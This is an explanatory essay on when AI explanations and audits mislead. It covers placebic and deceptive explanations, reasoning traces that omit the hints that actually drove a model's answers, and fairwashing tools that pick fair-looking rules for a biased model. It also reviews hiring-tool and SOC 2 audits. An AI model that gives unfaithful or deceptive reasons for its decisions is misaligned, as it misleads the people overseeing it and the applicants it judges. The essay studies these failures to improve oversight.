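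A placebic explanation similarly has the form of a reason but carries no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested some in a meal-planning app. Thirty people, 10 in each of three groups, chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. One group saw no explanations. Another saw sentences such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third saw real explanations, which included calories, nutritional values and the app's certainty about each recommendation.

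Two of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all 10 in the third group. Eight people in the placebic group agreed that the explanations made the algorithm easier to understand. Nobody without explanations chose the salad the app recommended for lunch, but four people in each of the other groups did.

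Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues describe their results without testing them statistically. The placebic text also had some content, since it promised the best result from the recommended meal, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result. But the study suggests a better way to test explanations. Suppose recruiters trust a hiring tool more when it explains its scores. To know whether the content of the explanations made the difference, the vendor would have to show other recruiters an empty explanation, such as "This applicant scored 62 because the algorithm calculated a score of 62."

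### Answers that people can check for themselves

Bad explanations can also lower trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students reviewed 40 pictures that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs. Some students saw red boxes over the animal's eyes, ears or other telling features, which supposedly marked what the system had used. Others saw boxes over the background or a nondescript patch of fur, and the rest saw no boxes. Students who saw the unhelpful boxes underestimated the system's accuracy. Students who saw the sensible boxes did not estimate it to be higher than students who saw none.

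Unlike a placebo explanation, a box over the grass gives the students information, which may be why the results differ. It suggests that the system recognises dogs by their surroundings, and such a system may well fail on new pictures, so the students had some reason to expect more errors. However, the researchers drew the boxes by hand, and they point out that an accurate model may use a region that looks meaningless to people. A vendor whose tool works in an odd way could therefore lose trust by explaining it honestly, but keep that trust by showing reasons that only look sensible.

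Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, try to make sense of the conflicting research by asking whether users can easily check the system's answers and whether its explanations describe what it really did. When the answers are easy to check, as in telling a cat from a dog, people can judge the system by its performance and largely ignore the reasons it displays. Misleading explanations are most dangerous when the answers are hard to check.

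Sadeghi and colleagues tested this combination on 162 people with a fake AI system called SAL3. It predicted whether people were at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day and whether water was safe to drink. SAL3 guessed at random, and half of the predictions in the experiment were wrong. Participants made a prediction, saw SAL3's and could then change their own. One group also saw explanations, for example that 86.36% of people with similar ages, glucose levels and other features had a low risk of stroke. Such figures came from real data but had nothing to do with how SAL3 made its guesses.

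When SAL3 disagreed with participants, the odds that they switched to its answer were about twice as high if they saw an explanation, though the estimate is imprecise. Participants who saw explanations also said they trusted SAL3 more and were more confident in their final predictions. Hiring decisions are also hard to check, so they are more like these tasks than like telling cats from dogs.

### Citations that few people open

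A citation is an explanation that people can, in principle, check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got pages the researchers had picked at random from those found for other people's questions.

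People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. In the earlier experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search*, invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though Ding and colleagues counted hovering over a citation to see its web address as a check. People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. This doesn't prove that checking lowered trust, because people may have been more likely to check answers they already doubted. But when people had checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations (the average ratings were 7.55 and 7.73, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Random citations therefore seem to raise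 trust in a bad answer mainly when people don't check them.

### Accurate details about an unfair model

An explanation can mislead people even if they read it and everything in it is true. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a deliberately unfair model from the records of 20,000 people who had taken the American bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass, ignoring grades, class rank and all the other information in the records.

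The model was 93.7% accurate, but 94.8% of the candidates had passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would have been more accurate. Similarly, if only 5% of job applicants are suitable, a hiring tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate.

Participants saw eight candidates and the model's prediction for each, and judged whether the candidate would pass. Three groups received different amounts of "trust junk", material that makes people trust a model without helping them assess it. The first group, of 28 people, saw the candidate's profile and learned that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the system. The second group, of 27, also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third group, of 28, saw all this plus short profiles of three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate's scores with other people's.

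The profiles were especially misleading. They showed similar candidates' real exam results, mostly passes, but not the model's predictions for them. Someone looking at a Black man's profile therefore couldn't see that the model had predicted that all the others like him would fail. The charts covered every item in the records, which implied that the model had used them all.

| | First two groups combined | Group with the most detail |
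|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 75.3% | 89.3% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (scale score) | 26.4 | 34.2 |

The average score for trust in the model also rose, from 16.8 in the first group to 25.3 in the group with the most detail. The accuracy figure alone probably doesn't explain the higher agreement, because the second group saw it too.

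The effect on perceived fairness was less clear. Correll and colleagues asked about race, gender, overall bias and ethics, and only the answers about race differed significantly between groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 on average, compared with 4.8 in both other groups. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the first group mentioned possible problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out exactly what the model did.

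The experiment was small and added several kinds of detail at once, so it cannot show which of them made the difference. It does show that an explanation needs to be more than accurate. A vendor could verify every number on such a screen and still leave recruiters with a worse idea of how its tool treats people. The model predicted that none of the Black men would pass, and telling recruiters this would have helped them more than all the charts.

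### Does it help to show the reasoning?

Many recent AI systems write out a series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. Users may see the trace or a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing either one helps people judge answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. The researchers gave high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

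Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

The researchers define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct. If someone accepts 10 answers and 4 are wrong, her false trust is 40%. The difference column in the table measures discrimination, as in the earlier example of 100 hiring tools.

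| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference, in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

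Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell whether it is right. Their figures do not support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but about the same share of wrong ones, whereas a purely persuasive trace would have raised acceptance of both. The group that saw traces had an overall accuracy of 60.4%, the same as the group that saw arguments for and against.

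The group with no explanation also had the highest false trust, which conflicts with the paper's statement that traces and one-sided arguments increased it. Palod and colleagues suggest that this group did badly because its members knew too little to judge an answer on its own. But the researchers recruited all five groups the same way, so if people with little knowledge did better with an explanation, it presumably helped them.

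The conclusion is better supported for one-sided arguments, the only explanations associated with higher acceptance of wrong answers. But even these arguments raised acceptance of right answers more, by 14 points compared with four for wrong answers.

People shown arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the seven-point difference from the group with no explanation could easily be due to chance. The 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers with traces is better supported, though still uncertain in a study of this size. The better type of explanation also depends on which mistake is worse. An employer who worries about missing good applicants might prefer the trace, while one who worries about rejecting people for bad reasons might prefer to see the case against each score.

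False trust also depends on how often the system is right, which in this experiment was half the time. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a system that was right 90% of the time, false trust would be about 9% with no explanation and 7% with a trace. A vendor could therefore report low false trust simply because its tool was accurate on the test cases, even if its explanations did nothing. The difference between the two acceptance rates does not depend on the system's accuracy in this way.

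Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to whether they helped people catch errors. Participants rated one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, and traces 56.5% of the time, even though a different model wrote the arguments after the answer existed. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers as correct, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were right. This fits Nguyen's suggestion that people stop inquiring once something feels clear. A survey asking recruiters whether they find a tool's explanations helpful could therefore favour explanations that win agreement over ones that help recruiters catch errors.

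### Explanations of wrong answers

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of explanations designed to deceive, whereas the wrong answers in the previous experiment were unintentional. In an experiment, 589 people rated statements such as news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. Some feedback only called the statement true or false. Other feedback added an explanation by GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to complete "This is false because..." or "This is true because...", whether or not that was correct.

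Calling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Calling a true headline false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation increased the label's effect by more than 40%. People who did well on a test of resisting their first, intuitive answer were no less susceptible.

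Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues think novelty and emotional content may be responsible. Honest explanations may also have had less effect because someone who already believes a true headline can't move much further towards believing it. The researchers selected the explanations for quality, so ordinary AI mistakes might be less convincing.

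Deceptive explanations were less effective when their reasons did not logically support the conclusion. A recruiter can see that "rejected because the applicant has 12 years of experience" is a strange reason, but she would need data to tell that "rejected because applicants with this profile usually leave within a year" is false.

People may also not read explanations closely enough to notice even a strange reason. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first prediction, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final prediction. Some also saw coloured highlights, a bar chart or a text showing which facts about the student had counted most towards the suggestion.

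When the system disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They had some ability to tell its correct answers from its errors, but not much. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but the system alone scored 73%, so an employer would have gained no accuracy by having people oversee it.

Written explanations seem to have been risky for people with no experience of AI, who switched 76.7% of the time when the system was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Experienced users who saw the same kind of text switched 51.1% and 36.9% of the time, respectively. The researchers did not set out to compare these subgroups, so the figures are only suggestive.

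Spillner and colleagues also tested participants by hiding an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation. Of the participants who took this test, 87% missed the instruction. The researchers first thought these people had not taken the study seriously, but participants who decided quickly were about as accurate as the rest. The instruction was also in an easy case where everyone already agreed with the system. Across all cases, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the system agreed with them.

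Any plan to catch errors by having people read explanations is weaker when the people and the AI share a bias. If a recruiter and a hiring tool are both biased against career breaks, for example, they will agree about the applicants affected, and the recruiter is least likely to read the explanations when they agree.

### A displayed reason may not be the real one

Even careful reading won't help if the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it does not describe how the system reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a reasoning trace as faithful if the user's question affects the answer through the displayed steps. The trace is unfaithful if something in the question changes the answer through a shortcut that the steps do not reveal, even if the steps look sensible.

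Researchers can test for shortcuts by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that the answer is B. If the model then changes its answer to B but its reasoning trace never mentions the hint, the trace has omitted the reason for the change. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that language models frequently fail this test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which reordering multiple-choice options reduced accuracy by up to 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order and justified whichever option the models had chosen.

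Another approach is to cut the trace short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If corrupting a crucial step leaves the answer unchanged, the answer probably did not depend on that step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work showing that models can keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

Traces are sometimes faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an earlier finding that models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the earlier study used only one type of hint. Faithfulness also varies with the model and the task, and tends to be higher when a model needs the written steps to solve the problem, as a person might need paper for a long multiplication. That is less reassuring for a hiring tool, which could judge a CV without writing anything down and then produce reasons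 for its judgment.

Whether an explanation is faithful is also separate from whether it is useful. The traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment may have helped people even if the traces weren't faithful, perhaps because confused reasoning often accompanies a wrong answer. An explanation can also be faithful when the decision it explains is bad. Faithfulness matters most when someone wants to know whether a tool will treat the next applicant properly, or whether it used something it should have ignored. If a tool rejected a woman because of her postcode but gave the reason as "insufficient management experience", she might spend a year gaining experience and be rejected again.

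### Choosing an explanation that looks fair

Fairwashing means making people believe that a model respects ethical values when it does not. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* how to do this with explanations. Companies often explain a complicated model by building a simple one that imitates its decisions and presenting the simple model's rules as the reasons. Many sets of rules may imitate the original about equally well. The researchers' program, LaundryML, searches these sets for one that closely matches an unfair model but treats groups more equally than the model does.

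Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and a hiring tool invites 200 of the men and 150 of the women to interview. To explain these decisions, the vendor publishes a simple rule, "a degree and three years of experience," which would select 180 men and 170 women. The rule could match the tool's decisions for 960 applicants, or 96%. The other 40 would be 20 men whom only the tool invites and 20 women whom only the rule would select. The tool's invitation rate is 10 percentage points higher for men than for women, but under the published rule the gap is only two points. An employer who hears that the explanation is 96% accurate has no reason to suspect that most of the unfair treatment is in the other 4% of decisions.

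Counterfactual explanations allow similar tricks. They tell someone what would have changed a decision, for example, "You would have been invited if you had one more year of experience." *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that some programs let the provider choose which features these explanations may mention. If the provider leaves out sex and ethnicity, the explanations will never reveal discrimination on those grounds.

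The later paper *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) suggests that fairwashing would be hard to detect. It found that misleading rules built to explain one set of decisions could also justify later unfair decisions by the same model, so testing the explanation on new applicants might not expose the deception. The rules could also justify decisions by other models. The paper proposes measuring the range of unfairness among all the simple explanations that closely match a model. If some show almost no gap between men and women and others show a large one, a close match is not evidence of fairness. In the example, counting how many men and women the tool invited would be more direct.

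### What makes an explanation useful

People can use explanations well when they have something to compare them with. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims to fact-check with help from an AI system. Some participants saw the reasons for its verdict, some saw the reasons for its uncertainty, and some saw only the verdict restated with the system's level of certainty. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click. Participants rated these documents the most useful source, whether or not the system was right.

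According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the documents to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Access to sources also helped in an earlier experiment described in *PaperTrail* (2026). Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones.

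Convenience may partly explain the contrast with Ding and colleagues' participants, who checked fewer than one answer in 10. But Warren and colleagues also told people that their job was to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They had changed the task after early testers concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. A recruiter with 200 applications has less time for each decision and may see her job as filling the vacancy, so she would probably check less.

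Some designs try to make people think before they agree, for example by having users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Spillner and colleagues cite research in which such techniques reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. In their own results, the longer people had spent on their first choice, the less willing they were to change it, which may be a drawback because the AI was sometimes right.

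A hiring vendor could apply these findings by linking each reason to the line of the CV it came from. A recruiter can check and dispute a reason such as "Score reduced by 15 points for a gap between 2021 and 2023". The vendor would first have to make sure the reason was faithful. It could fill the gap in a copy of the CV and see whether the score rose by 15 points, then change details the explanation does not mention, such as the name and postcode, and see whether the score stayed the same.

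The vendor should also test whether its explanations help recruiters catch mistakes. It could take applications that experts had already agreed how to assess, plant errors in some of the tool's scores, and show the scores to recruiters with real explanations, placebic ones or none. The real explanations would have helped if recruiters who saw them rejected more of the planted errors without also rejecting more of the correct scores. If they only made recruiters agree with the tool more often, they would help the vendor sell it, but the vendor would have no evidence that they improved hiring.

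## When does an audit reassure people without checking anything that matters?

An employer may not want to take a vendor's word for how its hiring tool treats applicants, even if the vendor has tested the tool carefully. In an audit, someone else examines the tool and reports what they found. Unlike certification, an audit doesn't have to end in a badge, and a good one may end in a list of faults. It can go wrong in at least six ways:

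- Scope. The auditor examines one product while the employer buys another.
- Standard. The auditor measures something the employer doesn't care about, or sets a bar that almost any tool would clear.
- Access. The auditor sees documents the vendor wrote, but not the software or its results.
- Independence. The auditor needs the vendor's money and is slow to criticise it.
- Publication. The vendor keeps the report secret or releases only its kindest sentence.
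- Consequences. The vendor fails, publishes the result and carries on as before.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* raises much the same issues in four questions: who is conducting the audit, what they are auditing, why, and how. When these questions have no good answers, a company can use the audit for audit washing, which means claiming credit for safety or fairness it hasn't worked to achieve. The paper argues that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it should have exposed. An employer who relies on a poor audit and stops checking the tool herself can end up worse off than if there had been no audit.

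An audit can also do well on some of the six points and badly on others. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and campaigners, Facebook (now Meta) asked Laura Murphy, who had worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead an audit of its civil rights record. The final report, published in 2020, was 89 pages long and harshly critical, so the audit did well on independence and publication. But nothing obliged Facebook to act on it, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would not make every change the auditors wanted. The German Marshall Fund asks whether an audit can count as a success if its most concrete result is a vague promise.

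### What HireVue's auditors examined

In April and May 2020, the consultancy ORCAA audited part of the software that HireVue sells for assessing job applicants. Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a well-known book on harmful algorithms, leads ORCAA. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the audit covered pre-built assessments for people starting their careers. Applicants answered interview questions on a webcam and played psychometric games, and the software scored them in eight areas, such as communication, adaptability and cognitive ability. The employer invited the highest-ranked applicants to an interview in person, rejected the lowest-ranked and sent the rest to a human reviewer.

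ORCAA read HireVue's documents, then asked people how the software might fail and what that would mean for them. It spoke to HireVue's staff, a customer, an AI fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked the concerns and listed what HireVue planned to do about the most pressing ones.

The main legal standard was the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in American hiring. It divides the pass rate of the least successful group by that of the most successful group, and the result should be at least 0.8. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.93, which meets the standard. The rule also allows much larger gaps. If 500 of 1,000 men and 410 of 1,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.82, which still meets the standard even though chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 90 people.

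HireVue therefore also tested whether differences were statistically significant. Its policy was not to release an assessment if both tests pointed to discrimination. If the evidence was partial or inconclusive, HireVue would advise employers not to use the assessment to reject anyone.

ORCAA's audit did not cover HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes chosen by the employer, such as sales or performance reviews. For the pre-built assessments, ORCAA asked whether the software gave applicants the same scores as trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have, not whether people with high scores go on to do the job well. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's account of which improvements it had made without checking it.

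### The press release, and an objection to it

ORCAA's first finding was that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue quoted this line in a January 2021 press release. An employer could easily take it to mean that an outsider had tested the software and found it fair.

The Brookings paper *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* objected that the press release misrepresented the audit. ORCAA had not analysed HireVue's data independently, evaluated its models directly, or examined the types of model most likely to be biased. The paper added that HireVue had put the audit behind a nondisclosure agreement, although HireVue's website now hosts ORCAA's eight-page description of the audit.

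ORCAA says it encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness. Hiring new graduates may well do that, but the choice doesn't really answer the objection, because nobody examined the custom assessments that learn from managers' performance reviews and can also learn the managers' prejudices.

ORCAA is fairly honest about the audit's limits. Its document says on the first page that the audit was not comprehensive and near the end that ORCAA did not verify the improvements. But it also says that HireVue ensures "every assessment" complies with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age, a sweeping claim for an audit that relied on documents and covered one use of one type of product. A reader would need all eight pages, not just the press release, to allow for these limits.

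### A deeper audit of a similar product

Pymetrics, which also sells hiring assessments, took part in a more thorough audit with researchers from Northeastern University. The comparison below draws on Brookings's account.

| | HireVue and ORCAA | Pymetrics and Northeastern |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors examined | Documents about one use of pre-built assessments | Documents, data and source code for seven models |
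| How they chose it | HireVue picked the case, with ORCAA's encouragement | The auditors picked some models at random from recent clients |
| What the company knew beforehand | It took part in the discussions throughout | The auditors didn't tell it what the examination would involve |
| Payment | HireVue paid a firm that lives by auditing | Pymetrics paid a grant before the results were in |
| Publication | Under a nondisclosure agreement | An academic paper, with the code and data kept confidential |

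Random selection matters because a vendor probably knows which of its models are weakest. Suppose it has 20 models and four are biased. If the vendor chooses which model to have audited, it can pick an unbiased one. An auditor who picks one at random has a 20% chance of finding a biased model, and one who picks seven at random has an 85% chance of finding at least one.

The Northeastern team also tested the code on made-up data to see how it behaved under unusual conditions. They concluded that the process for building models met the legal standard on discrimination, but did not publish bias statistics for the finished models. An employer therefore learned that pymetrics had a sound procedure for catching unfair models, but not how much bias remained in the model she might buy.

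Pymetrics paid for its audit too, so payment alone doesn't explain the difference. Brookings points out that the academics had other sources of income, whereas an auditing firm has to keep selling audits to stay in business. Two cases are too few to show that this is why the audits differed. But the terms of the pymetrics audit would have protected any auditor to some degree, because the company could not withhold payment over a bad result or stop the researchers from reporting one.

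### New York makes audits compulsory

Both companies volunteered for their audits, but New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires audits of some hiring software. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before they use it, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares outcomes by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply even if the audit finds large disparities, though other discrimination laws still apply.

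For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13.

Nobody can tell from the outside whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and under the city's rules the tool's output generally has to outweigh every other factor or override a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this description. An employer that uses a screening tool every day can post nothing on the grounds that its recruiters make the decisions, and its website will look the same as that of an employer with no such software.

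An employer whose audit turns out badly also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. If many employers do this, the published audits will show better results than audits of all the tools in use would. Applicants who read them would think hiring software is better than it is, even if every published figure were correct.

Enforcement has done little to fix this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

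The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers obey the law, because applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody tells them it exists, and those who tried to complain might not have got through.

### The allegations against Delve

ORCAA left data security out of its audit of HireVue because cybersecurity was outside its expertise. It accepted the company's assurances, noting that HireVue had other certifications, including SOC 2. Audits often rely on other audits, so a problem with SOC 2 reports could affect any audit that depends on them.

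A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on whether a company has the security measures it describes. In the more demanding version, Type II, the auditor also tests whether those measures worked over a period of time. The company describes its own systems, but the auditor has to design the tests and reach the conclusions. Large customers often refuse to buy software from a vendor without one of these reports.

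Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software that was supposed to use AI to get companies through this process in days. In March 2026 one or more former customers accused it of fraud. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, analysed files from a leaked spreadsheet of customers' draft reports. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same sentence about security software. DeepDelver alleges that everything apart from a signature, a short company description and two diagrams came from one template, and that drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before customers had supplied those details. It also alleges that the platform offered customers minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that auditors signed the reports without doing the checks.

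Delve denies the allegations. Its founders called them a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates.

Templates could explain a good part of the evidence. The count shows only that the 493 reports shared particular sentences, many of which two honest reports might also share, though news coverage often describes the reports as nearly identical. The test conclusions are harder to explain by templates. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customers had left. If each company independently had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all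 259 lost none would be only about 7%. All 259 reports were also missing the same word in a conclusion about security incidents.

The best defence is probably that these were drafts. An auditor might start from standard wording and replace it after examining the evidence. The final reports could be sound if the auditors did this, but counting repeated sentences in drafts cannot show whether they did. DeepDelver says they didn't. However, DeepDelver is anonymous and comes from a company that, by its own account, knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies and kept quiet about them to win business.

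No public finding has resolved the matter. AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name, and will take action against members who broke professional standards. ComplianceHub.Wiki lists Delve as a co-defendant in a federal lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI models, but being named in a lawsuit doesn't show wrongdoing. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed Delve, has removed the company from its directory.

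### Why buyers did not notice

If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies passed worthless reports on to their customers, and few of those customers objected, partly because many never read them. DeepDelver says that quite a few large companies ticked a box and moved on as soon as they knew a report existed. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, says buyers took a signed report to mean they didn't need to look further. He runs a company that helps businesses assess their vendors, so he gains if they stop trusting these reports, but his description fits the earlier idea that people take some cues as permission to stop checking.

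Careful readers would also have had trouble noticing the repetition. SOC 2 reports are confidential, and a buyer normally sees one from each vendor. In a single report, a statement that no customers left during the period looks ordinary. It becomes suspicious only when compared with the same statement in 258 others. Even two reports side by side might not look alike, because a larger logo or a longer company description pushes the text onto different pages. DeepDelver found the repetition by searching the text of all the files at once.

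Accountants who check other firms' work seem to have faced a version of this problem. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new guidance for them. It warns that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough, and suggests comparing about five if something seems wrong. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests across files may mean a firm did not adapt its work to each client. The article does not mention Delve.

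The companies that bought the reports had little reason to complain. DeepDelver's company negotiated the price down from $15,000 to $6,000 and expected to spend far less time than a normal audit takes. Staff noticed that the process seemed too easy, but the salespeople kept naming well-known customers and said that no client had ever failed an audit. That last claim should have worried the staff because, as in the earlier arithmetic on certification, a report that every company gets can't distinguish good companies from bad ones.

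Some buyers did discover the problem by sending detailed questionnaires and asking for the report of a penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. DeepDelver's company had never had one, and says it lost several deals while it tried to fix its security. These buyers didn't need to know anything about Delve, because they asked for evidence that a company with real security would already have had.

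### In defence of imperfect audits

Even the limited HireVue audit changed the product. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed by ethnic group, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap. It also began telling candidates whether an algorithm would evaluate them.

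It isn't clear that the first change helped the candidates. The software now sends a similar share of each group's videos to a human reviewer, but candidates who give short answers may have scored higher with a human than with the software. To find out, HireVue would have to compare the scores that human reviewers and the software give the same answers. Still, without the audit, HireVue might not have found the difference between groups.

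The realistic alternative to a weak audit may also be no public audit. Brookings gives the example of Amazon, which found that its own tool for analysing CVs was biased against women and eventually stopped using it. Amazon didn't tell the public, who learned about it from a Reuters reporter a few years later. Smaller vendors may not have the staff to find such a problem themselves, and an outside auditor can provide the expertise.

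Early audits can also help auditors learn how to do the work. Financial auditors now work under common standards, and they can be liable if they help a client commit fraud, even through negligence. When the German payments company Wirecard turned out to be missing $2 billion, its auditor's reputation suffered too. Brookings found almost none of this in AI auditing. It suggested that under clear standards, the HireVue exercise might not qualify as an audit and would have to be called a case study or a review.

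But professional rules don't guarantee careful audits. SOC 2 already had detailed standards, licensed auditors and reviews by other accountants before anyone accused Delve. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, published the month before the allegations, accountants complained that software vendors' marketing was pushing audit firms to cut corners to compete. If buyers can't tell a careful audit from a careless one, the careless firm can charge less and win the work. AI auditing would need the same rules and someone to regularly repeat a sample of finished audits, as New York's comptroller did with the city's checks.

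### Weak audits and misleading ones

The defence works for audits that are honest about their limits. A narrow scope makes an audit weak, but an employer who knows that ORCAA examined only pre-built assessments can ask HireVue for separate evidence about the custom ones. Likewise, a reader who knows that auditors read a company's documents but did not test its software can trust the audit less. Facebook did not adopt all its auditors' proposals, which limited the good the audit did but did not make the report untrue.

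An audit misleads when people have good reason to think the auditor checked more than she did. A press release can make an honest report misleading by leaving out its limits. Giving a low standard an impressive name can also mislead, such as calling a tool "fair" when it has only met the four-fifths rule. Selective publication is harder to spot, because each published report may be accurate and complete while unfavorable ones go unpublished.

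An audit also misleads people when it hides the auditor's dependence on the vendor. An employer who knows that a vendor paid its auditor can allow for that when she reads the report. But no such allowance is possible if the vendor or its consultant wrote the auditor's conclusions, because the report is valuable only if someone else reached them. If that happened at Delve, the reports would have misled readers even about companies with excellent security.

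Companies could keep many weak audits from misleading anyone by announcing them more modestly. HireVue might have written, "A consultancy we paid reviewed our documents on one type of assessment and found that our testing process met a legal standard on race, ethnicity, gender and age. It did not test our software or examine our custom assessments." Employers who read that would know what they still had to ask.

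## Can a charge of ethics washing be tested?

A company can look responsible by publishing ethical principles, appointing an advisory board or signing a pledge. Critics call this ethics washing if the company does these things instead of changing its conduct. Safety washing means misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that its maker makes safety a high priority. For example, an AI lab might feature its safety team in interviews but give the team little power.

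Both terms come from "greenwashing", which the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in the 1980s to criticise hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake. The hotels also saved money on laundry. But reusing towels saves water whatever the hotel's motive, so it isn't obvious when such an accusation is fair.

### Where the charge comes from

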